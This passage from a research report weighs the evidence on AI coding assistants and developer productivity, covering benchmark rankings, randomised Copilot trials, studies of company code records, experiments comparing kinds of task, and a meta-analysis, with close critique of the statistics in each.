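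One task, in which the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program, shows how strict this can be. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed, although SWE-bench's graders would normally have passed it.

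That is closer to real review, but each blocker is one project's judgement, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. The grader also relies partly on a language model's judgement. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than Pro, but describe this in one place as fewer wrong passes and in another as fewer wrong passes and wrong failures. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Outsiders can't easily check the result because the tasks are kept private to prevent contamination. The agent still submits a finished change without getting review comments to respond to.

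A model's score can also depend on its instructions, as METR had suggested. For its FrontierCode runs, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary changes, and that "the goal is clean, mergeable code". OpenAI's coding product gives the model similar instructions, so the score is a fair measure of what its customers get, though not of the model alone.

DeepSWE also tests how code behaves, but it uses new tests instead of borrowing existing ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its 113 new tasks were written for 91 existing repositories and never merged into them, so no model can have seen the solutions in the projects' histories. People wrote the tests by hand to accept any solution that behaves correctly, and the agents work without internet access. The reference solutions average 668 lines. This design removes several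 of Pro's faults, but messy code can still pass the tests.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks that are further from ordinary maintenance, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Each task has a budget of 20 hours.

These tests do not rank the leading models in the same order. OpenAI's release compares six models on three of them:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
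|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 53.5% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% | 55.8% |

The rank correlation between DeepSWE and FrontierCode is −0.2, so for these six models, the order on one test doesn't predict the order on the other. Many of the gaps are small enough to be luck, especially on DeepSWE, where a single task is worth nearly a point. The clearest exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which practically ties with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, trails it by about ten points when the grader also considers code quality, and scores only a third as much on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line.

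Some companies that depend on these models no longer rely on public scores. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor, whose code editor works with models from several laboratories, built its own benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched how developers responded to new models.

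## Records of ordinary work inside companies

Companies have detailed records of their programmers' work, because GitHub and similar systems store every change with its author and date. Researchers can use these records to study an AI assistant without setting anyone a task. They compare what people produce with and without the tool, usually by counting pull requests, commits or lines of code. Nobody has to time their own work, and one study can follow thousands of developers for months.

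Some companies first offer the tool to a random part of their staff, which makes the comparison a randomised experiment. More often, people or firms start using the tool on different dates for their own reasons, and researchers use difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from ten pull requests a month to thirteen after adopting an assistant, while a colleague without it goes from ten to eleven. Researchers would attribute two of the three extra pull requests to the assistant. That is correct only if the first developer would also have reached eleven without it. If the developer adopted the assistant because a busy project was starting, the estimate is too high.

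### Three experiments with random access

Cui and colleagues analysed experiments that randomly offered GitHub Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool, to developers at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The researchers counted each pull request as one completed task.

| Company | Developers | Start | Who got access | Weekly pull requests before | Change among users | Standard error |
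|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 | A random half, for eight months | 0.86 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | July 2023 | A random 61%, for four months | 0.13 | +18% | 19 points |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Autumn 2023 | Everyone within weeks, in random order | 0.73 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 | – | – | – | +26.08% | 10.3 points |

(The combined number of developers is slightly lower than the sum of the three rows.)

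The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise results, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of it and the manufacturer for only 6%, although the manufacturer had the most developers. Everyone at the manufacturer had access after about six weeks, which left little time for a comparison. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own.

The estimates are imprecise mainly because pull requests are rare. There were no pull requests in 63% of the weekly records at Microsoft and 87% of those at Accenture. A 26% increase on Microsoft's average is about one extra pull request per developer every four or five weeks.

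The 26% is also the effect on developers who started using Copilot, and many of those with access did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in May the company gave everyone access because other developers were asking for it. The researchers estimate the effect on users essentially by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. With take-up of 42.5% in one group and 0.5% in the other, a 26% gain for users appears as an 11% gap between the groups. A company that only offers its staff such a tool should expect a gain closer to 11%.

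Accenture ran a second experiment, which it abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this result lowers the combined gain to 21%.

### When people or firms choose the date

Most evidence on newer tools comes from difference-in-differences, and the three experiments offer a rare check on that method. Cui and colleagues also applied it to the experimental data, ignoring the random assignment. It estimated gains of 8% at Microsoft (27% in the experiment), 53% at Accenture (18% in the experiment) and 2% at the manufacturer (54% in the experiment). The experimental results are too imprecise to prove the method wrong at any one company. But its estimates were lower than the experimental ones at two companies and higher at the third, so researchers can't simply adjust such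 estimates up or down.

In September 2023, Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, gave its coding language model, CodeFuse, to 335 programmers in two departments. It did not tell 884 programmers in other departments about the model, and it did not assign the groups at random. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) matched programmers from the two groups by experience, grade and earlier output. They report that CodeFuse increased the number of lines of code by 55%. Lines that programmers accepted from the model account for 11 to 18 percentage points of this increase, and the paper attributes the rest to time saved.

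The size of this gain is doubtful. Only two departments used the tool, so a deadline in one of them could look like an effect of AI. The paper's text also contradicts its conclusion by describing output as falling in the group with CodeFuse and rising in the other, though the starting values it gives for each group suggest that the labels were swapped. The 55% also appears to be a difference in logarithms, which is close to a percentage change only when it is small. The exact conversion is an increase of about 73%. Both figures measure lines of code, and developers in the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues wrote more lines with AI while working more slowly.

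The gain at Ant Group was 67% among programmers with a year's experience or less, and not statistically significant among the rest. Senior programmers accepted about the same share of the model's suggestions but asked for far fewer. Cui and colleagues also estimated larger gains for newer and more junior staff, though the differences could be due to chance. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers on GitHub, found instead that experienced developers benefited most. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

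A longer record from a single company shows a larger effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, with no limit on spending. They produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and their output kept growing as they used it more. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

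Some of that doubling would probably have happened without AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was similar at all levels of seniority, but it was concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in old ones. This fits the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI saves less time in mature codebases. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose how heavily to use AI. He and colleagues also consider the company an unusually favourable case.

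### From code to finished software

More pull requests may not mean that customers get more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and include project plans and calendars as well as code. The paper compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption longer at some firms than at others, and the comparison assumes that these delays are unrelated to how fast a firm was already growing.

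| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished issues and projects | Small gain, not significant | Small gain, not significant |

An issue counts as finished only once its code is in use. For agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, so at most about half of the estimated 23% rise in pull requests reached users. A gain of several percent is still possible. Issues could have become bigger, which would hide a real increase in output, so Chen and Stratton used a machine learning model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

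The study attributes the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested other possible reasons. Teams may spend the time they save on testing or on old problems in the code, and cautious companies may use AI mainly for minor bugs instead of new features.

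In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* described a similar pattern, with up to 180% more coding activity but only 30% more software releases. The figures come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The paper leaves out software that companies keep private, but it follows code through more stages than the other studies. It compares each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

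| Outcome 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Code completion, adopted in 2022 | Interactive agents, adopted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The 180% increase in commits and 30% increase in releases in MIT Sloan's account are sums of effects from separate groups. Code completion added 36% to commits, interactive agents 109%, and agents working unsupervised another 34%. The figure for releases adds 10% and 20%. The researchers did not observe the full increase in any one group of developers.

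These figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as busy ones. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The 62% figure is more relevant to an employer of full-time programmers.

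The release figures cover only the small minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. These developers were probably more active than average, so part of the drop from 109% to 20% may come from comparing different groups. Demirer and colleagues found a similar decline among developers at all levels of earlier activity, so this problem is less serious.

To explain the decline, they use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor of G while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

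[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on input from the previous one, and σ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. The results for code completion fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A low σ means that extra code helps little without extra human work. With 3.28 times as many lines, the formula predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits and, after two further stages, 9% more releases.

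Under these assumptions, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and chose its two parameters to fit five results, so the precise limit deserves little weight.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, an indication of use, stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them.

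### From a coding task to a whole job

If coding takes up a share s of working time and an assistant cuts coding time by a fraction r, total working time falls by s × r. With a coding share of 30% and the 42% time reduction from ANZ's trial, total working time falls by 0.30 × 0.42, or about 13%.

The 30% is an assumption, well above the 11% that Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 and the 17% in the earlier Microsoft study.

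Extra review reduces the saving. If review takes up a share v of working time and grows by a fraction k, the saving becomes

s × r − v × k

Kumar and colleagues put code review at 5% of the week. Using that share throughout gives these results:

| Share of time spent coding | No extra review | Review takes 50% longer | Review takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 4.6% saved | 2.1% saved | 0.4% lost |
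| 17% | 7.1% saved | 4.6% saved | 2.1% saved |
| 30% | 12.6% saved | 10.1% saved | 7.6% saved |

If developers spend as much of their time coding as they reported in 2024, doubling review time would cancel the whole benefit of an assistant. Even without extra review, an assistant can't save more time than the programmer used to spend coding. If coding takes 30% of the week and an assistant reduces that to zero, the programmer works 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

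The amount of code can still grow far more than the amount of finished work. A programmer who saves 12.6% of the week could do about 14% more of everything, including design, meetings and support, or could put all the saved time into coding and write 72% more code. A study that counts code could therefore find a gain of between 14% and 72% from the same assistant, depending on how programmers use the saved time.

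The formula also adds up hours as if one person did all the work, but in a company one person's changes wait for another's review. If a team's reviewers can review 100 changes a month and its programmers start submitting 130, the team still merges only 100 unless reviewers spend more time or check less carefully.

This calculation doesn't hold for agents that also debug, test and review, because they save time on more of the job. If an agent cut the time for coding, debugging and review by 42% each, the shares of 11%, 9% and 5% from the 2024 survey would give a total saving of 10.5%, compared with 4.6% from faster coding alone. Those shares are also out of date for developers who work mainly through agents. If agents could do every stage without human review, the remaining human work would no longer limit the saving.

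The company studied by He and colleagues moved some way in this direction. Within months of the doubling target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. The number of pull requests per human reviewer still doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which suggests the lighter review did no immediate harm, though structural problems in the code can take longer to appear.

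Checking code still slows other teams down. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests was rarely a bottleneck for the team any more, but that verification, code review and security had become bottlenecks, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

### What counts of changes leave out

A count of pull requests gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new payment system. Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests typically stay fairly stable in size within one organisation. This assumption is reasonable for a code-completion tool over a few months, but less so for agents. At the company with the doubling target, the additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so the count may understate the extra work.

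Counting each pull request as a gain can also leave out the work that extra code creates later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that after projects adopted coding agents, warnings from automated code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%. Maintainers may need more time for each later change to this code.

A target makes the count harder to interpret, because it gives staff a reason to submit changes they would once have thought unnecessary. He et al. found that developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but this doesn't show whether the extra changes were worth making.

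The tools can also shift work between people, which can distort even a randomised experiment. If developers with Copilot submit more changes, colleagues without it may spend more time reviewing them and have less time for their own code. Comparing the two groups then overstates Copilot's benefit, because the group without it produces less than it normally would. Microsoft reduced this risk by assigning about two thirds of its developers by team, so that close colleagues had the same access. Accenture assigned people individually.

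The work that people stop doing is even harder to see. At the company with the doubling target, managers had the largest percentage gain in pull requests. If they made time for this by doing less planning or giving junior staff less help, the code records would show only the gain.

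## Comparing results across kinds of task

Most experiments described so far each used only one kind of task, so comparing them also means comparing different people, tools and measures. A few avoided this by giving several kinds of task to similar people with the same tools.

### Several kinds of task in one experiment

In *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, Tan, Long and colleagues (2024) studied 27 computer science students in January 2024. Nine students worked on algorithm problems, nine on part of a small product management system, and nine on scripts that analyse data about open-source projects. Each student did one task with a code-completion tool (GitHub Copilot, Tabnine or CodeGeeX), then a similar one without AI. They had 90 minutes for each task, and anyone who ran out of time was counted as taking the full 90.

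| Outcome | Algorithm problem | Management system | Data-analysis script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with AI | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Finished without AI | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Rise in completion, percentage points | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Rise in completion, relative | 167% | 400% | 133% |
| Time reduction | 22% | 8% | 9% |
| Rise in code quality score, out of 3 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

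AI saved the most time on the algorithm problem and raised completion there by the most percentage points, but the management system had the largest relative rise in completion and the largest improvement in code quality.

The paper's text attributes the 22% time saving to the management system, but its table of results lists it under algorithm problems. Other figures in the paper show that the table is right. In the management system column, students with CodeGeeX took an average of 420 seconds longer with AI. The text attributes this to one student, who took 1,261 seconds longer. The other two finished neither task, so their difference was zero and the average for the three was 420 seconds.

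All these comparisons depend on very few people. With nine students per task, the algorithm problem's lead in percentage points comes from one student. The 400% rise is so large because only one student finished the management system without AI. If two had, the rise would have been 150%.

The time limit also makes the measured savings too small. On the management system, four students ran out of time both with and without AI, which counted as no change. Another four finished only with AI, in about 69 minutes on average. Their average saving counted as 21 minutes, no matter how far past the limit they would have gone without AI. The true saving on this task could therefore be much larger than 8%.

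Tan and colleagues awarded quality points for each required step that the code carried out, so the quality score is mostly a finer measure of completion and does not settle the matter either. It suggests that students got further with the management system when they had AI. The researchers think this is because the task involved many similar operations, such as adding, changing and deleting records. Students accepted 40% of the tools' suggestions on that task, compared with 31% on the algorithm problems.

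The most serious weakness is that students always did the task with AI first. Thirteen students finished only the task with AI and none finished only the task without it, a difference too large to be chance. But students may also have been tired by the second task, or it may have been harder, although Tan and colleagues tried to match the difficulty, for instance by choosing two contest problems with the same rating.

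Practice would have had the opposite effect, and the size of that effect may have differed between tasks. The first management task asked for commands for merchants and the second asked for similar commands for customers, while a second algorithm problem needs a new idea. If practice helped more with the management system, the experiment would underestimate AI's benefit there relative to its benefit on algorithm problems.

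Tan and colleagues also conclude that AI may hinder highly experienced people, because five of the seven students who finished both tasks took longer with AI. This evidence is weak because the seven includes only students who finished the task without AI within 90 minutes, and so only those for whom that task went well.

### Puzzles and bug fixes

Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Rocks Coding, Not Development*, ran a larger experiment with a better design. They recruited 109 students with at least a year of professional experience, mostly as interns. Nearly all were postgraduates. The researchers randomly assigned each student a task and, also at random, either gave them ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or did not. Everyone could search the web.

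One task was to solve two medium-difficulty puzzles on a website that graded the answers automatically. In one puzzle, people stand in a circle and every M-th person leaves, and the program has to print the order in which they leave. The other task was to fix two reported bugs in a small program that collects and displays the profile pictures of a user's contacts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Fixing each bug required changing a few lines in one file.

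Students with ChatGPT took 37 minutes on the puzzles, compared with 45 for those without it, an 18% reduction (p = 0.026). On the bug fixes, they took 34 minutes, compared with 36 for those without it, a 4% reduction that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). The share of tests that the students' code passed did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT significantly improved speed on puzzles but not on typical development work. However, one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that the two effects differ. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen student with ChatGPT beat a randomly chosen student without it about two thirds of the time on puzzles and 53% of the time on bug fixes. A rough test of the difference between those figures gives a p-value of about 0.2.

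An experiment needs many more people to compare two effects than to detect one, because four groups contribute random error instead of two. If d is the difference between the two effects on the log scale, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The reductions of 18% and 4% differ by 0.16 on this scale. With σ = 0.5, as in the earlier calculations, the formula requires about 300 people per group, or more than 1,200 in all. With 109 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a 42% reduction on one task and none on the other.

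Screen recordings suggest one reason ChatGPT might have helped less with bug fixing. Eight of the 25 students who used it for this task pasted in the instructions and a whole file of code and asked it to fix the code. They never tried to understand the program themselves, and often gave up or handed in a poor solution. Twelve others first asked ChatGPT to explain parts of the code, then discussed possible fixes with it. The other five, all strong programmers, read the code themselves, asked only a few specific questions, and often finished very quickly.

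These difficulties arise partly because a chat window, unlike a coding agent, has no access to the program or its tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the two tasks would differ with a tool from 2026.

### Conflicting rankings

In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the ranking was the other way round:

| Study | Algorithmic problems | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
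| Tan and colleagues | −22% | −8% for a management system, −9% for a data-analysis script |
| Wang and colleagues | −18% | −4% for bug fixes |
| Mozannar and colleagues | +11% | −17% for existing code, −26% for rearranging tables |

The way the experimenters presented the problems may partly explain this. Wang's students could paste a whole puzzle into ChatGPT, and most had it write a first version. Mozannar's participants had to type whatever they wanted the assistant to know, and their messages averaged only about 105 characters, so the assistant lost the advantage of a complete specification.

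The other tasks in the two experiments also differed. Mozannar's "existing code" tasks fitted in a single file. A participant might have to complete a short class that stores users and their passwords, with comments marking the missing parts. Wang's students had to find a fault before fixing it. Both kinds of task are small pieces of application work, but an assistant that completes code is much better suited to filling marked gaps than to finding a fault.

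Whether the model can solve the problem alone also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between kinds of task. Tan and colleagues checked beforehand that none of their three tools could solve the algorithm problems, but students still appeared to save more time on those than on the other tasks.

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review, describes a further experiment that compared ChatGPT with the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow among 44 people. ChatGPT led to better solutions for algorithmic problems and for using a library, while Stack Overflow led to better ones for debugging. Completion times did not differ significantly. Because the experiment compared two sources of help, a difference in time would be harder to find than in a comparison with working unaided.

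In three of the four experiments, the assistant did best or tied for best on algorithmic problems by at least one measure. All four tested completion or chat tools from before the spread of coding agents, and two of the three with that result had fewer than 50 participants.

### Averages from fourteen studies

The main statistical evidence that AI helps less in realistic conditions is a meta-analysis that Maier and colleagues published in May 2026. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which can reveal patterns too weak to see in any one of them. Maier and colleagues screened 10,115 records and found 14 studies that compared programmers' productivity with and without AI and reported enough figures to include.

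The studies used different units, so Maier and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a slight correction for small samples. A positive value means the group using AI did better. For example, if a task takes 100 minutes on average without AI and 80 with it, and the standard deviation is 50 minutes, g is about 0.4.

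The average over all studies was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and the type of setting accounted for about 36% of that variation.

| Setting | Studies | What they measured | Average effect | Studies at high or serious risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | Time in all seven | 0.73 | 7 |
| Companies | 3 | Time, commits and lines of code, one study each | 0.19 | 1 |
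| Open source | 4 | Time in one, commits in three | 0.01 | 1 |

If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.73 means the average person with AI does better than about 77% of people without it. An effect of 0.19 lowers that figure to 58%, and an effect of 0.01 lowers it to 50%, the same as no effect. Neither of the two smaller averages is statistically different from zero, but the p-value of 0.448 for companies implies a confidence interval of very roughly −0.3 to +0.7, so a substantial benefit is still possible there.

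Maier and colleagues suggest that the simpler tasks in laboratories may inflate the measured benefit. The difference between settings is probably real (p = 0.005), but the tasks may not be the cause. Most studies outside the laboratory counted output, which varies a lot from week to week, and that variation makes g smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI lets people do 26% more work per hour, which is the same as 21% less time per task. In a laboratory where the standard deviation of task times is half their mean, the standardized effect size, g, is 0.42. In a company where developers average one commit a week, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same improvement gives a g of only 0.17. The benefit looks less than half as large in the company, although AI helps equally in both places.

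Only two of the studies outside the laboratory measured time, and their results conflict. AI saved time in the trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues but slowed participants down in the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues. All participants in the Google trial did the same task, and Paradis and colleagues themselves call the trial a lab study, but the meta-analysis counts it as a company study. The categories therefore describe where the participants worked more than what they did.

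Study quality is another possible explanation. Maier and colleagues rated every laboratory study as having a high risk of bias, often because participants worked both with and without AI and the analysis did not account for carryover between the two conditions. Across all settings, studies with a higher risk of bias had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.08 for the rest. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.089), but there are too few studies to separate the effect of the laboratory setting from that of weaker methods.

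The participants also differed between studies. The two studies that raised the overall average most were both done in laboratories. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested beginners who were learning to program, and Weber and colleagues tested 24 people, most of them not professionals. Leaving out a single study could lower the average from 0.33 to as little as 0.24. Neither beginners nor such a small, mostly non-professional group is a good guide to what experienced staff would gain from the same tasks.

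The meta-analysis has a more basic limitation as a guide to choosing between algorithmic challenges and application tasks, because Maier and colleagues didn't test whether the type of task explained the variation in results. They tested six other possible explanations, including setting, programming language and level of experience. Their laboratory category includes Peng's web server task and an experiment in which students changed existing code, but not ANZ's short Python problems or the experiments by Tan, Wang and Mozannar, which compared different kinds of task directly.

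The average is also a poor guide to current tools. Maier and colleagues stopped searching for studies in December 2025, and six of the 14 studies tested GitHub Copilot, mostly with a model from the GPT-3 generation. The average stayed at about 0.33 as they added studies in order of publication, and they infer that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But an average that includes all the old studies changes slowly even if the newest tools are much better. More of the later studies also took place outside the laboratory, where measured effects were smaller, which could have offset an improvement in the tools.

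### How rarely researchers study the task itself

Some reviews nevertheless treat the influence of the task as established. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that the size and even the direction of AI's effect depend on expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the codebase. It cites the studies by Peng, Cui and Becker, among other evidence. The conclusion is plausible, but these three studies differ in all of those respects at once, as well as in their tools and measures.

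The review by Wittig and colleagues, which counted 187 measures in 45 papers, shows how little direct evidence there is. Of the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, only 15 discussed any outside factor that might have influenced their results, and only four discussed the complexity of the task or project. Together the papers mentioned 44 such factors, but 38 appeared in just one paper each, and Becker and colleagues alone discussed 21.

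Three of the four papers on complexity reported that AI helped less as complexity increased. At least two of the three measured time savings by asking developers for their impressions. In Becker's trial, developers could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower overall, though developers may well notice when an assistant struggles with a difficult task.

Asking developers about their work also tends to give more favourable results than measuring it. Wittig and colleagues classified 167 findings on productivity by direction. Of the findings based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Of the findings that only described a tendency, 81% were positive, compared with 54% of those tested statistically. They call these comparisons exploratory because several findings often came from the same paper. Still, if studies of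 one kind of task rely more on surveys, AI could appear to help more with that kind of task even if there is no real difference.

The review excludes studies in which all participants were students, so it leaves out the experiments by Tan and Wang, which are some of the most relevant evidence. This exclusion makes sense for a review about professional developers, but experiments that vary the task need many participants and a lot of time from each, and students are much cheaper to recruit.

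### The results side by side

Comparing published percentages is risky even when the people and tools are the same, because the percentages may measure different things. Michels and colleagues write that the study by Cui and colleagues "roughly halved" Peng's figure of 55%, but Peng's figure is a reduction in time and Cui's is an increase in the number of tasks. Cui's result is well under half of Peng's when both are measured as time saved (about 21% against 56%), and about a fifth when both are measured as gains in speed (26% against 126%). The gap between the toy server and ordinary work is therefore larger than the published percentages make it look, although the two studies also differ in much besides their tasks.

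The table below lists the main studies that compared work with and without AI. A minus sign means less time, a plus sign before a count means more output, and "n.s." marks a result reported as not statistically significant.

Among the studies that measured time, results range from 42% less time to 11% more for algorithmic problems, from 56% less to 4% less for set application tasks, and from 18% less to 19% more for developers' own tasks. These ranges overlap too much to predict a study's result from the kind of task alone. The tools also differ systematically, because the only results that include tools from 2026 are counts of output from ordinary work.

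| Study | Task | People | Tool date | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Short Python problems | 172 reports | 2023 | Self-reported time | −42% |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Algorithmic problems | 243 across all tasks | 2023–2024 | Time | +11% |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Existing code; tables | 243 across all tasks | 2023–2024 | Time | −17%; −26% |
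| Wang and colleagues | Puzzles; bug fixes | 109 | GPT-3.5 | Time | −18%; −4% (n.s.) |
| Tan and colleagues | Algorithm problem; management system; script | 27 | Early 2024 | Time, capped | −22%; −8%; −9% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Short C problems | 54 | Early 2025 | Time | −32% |
| Luo and colleagues | Modified algorithmic problems | 45 | Mid-2025 | Time, capped | −13% |
| Westpac | Seven set tasks | 60 | 2023 | Unclear | "46%" gain |
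| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server | 95, of whom 70 finished | 2022 | Time | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Ten-file change | 96 | Mid-2024 | Time, adjusted | −21% (significant only without adjustment) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Unfamiliar library | 52 | 2024 | Time | −8% (n.s.) |
| *Echoes of AI* | Small web application | 76 solutions | Late 2024 | Median time | −31% |
| Becker and colleagues | Own open-source tasks | 16 | Early 2025 | Time | +19% |
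| Becker and colleagues, follow-up | Own open-source tasks | 10 returning; 47 new | From August 2025 | Time | −18% (n.s.); −4% (n.s.) |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary company work | 4,867 | 2022–2023 | Pull requests | +26% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Ordinary company work | 1,219 | 2023 | Lines of code | +55% |
| He and colleagues | Ordinary company work | 802 | 2024–2026 | Pull requests | About +50% |
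| Chen and Stratton | Ordinary company work | 718 firms | Agents, to March 2026 | Pull requests; finished issues | +23%; small gain (n.s.) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public work on GitHub | Over 100,000 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Commits; releases | +109%; +20% |
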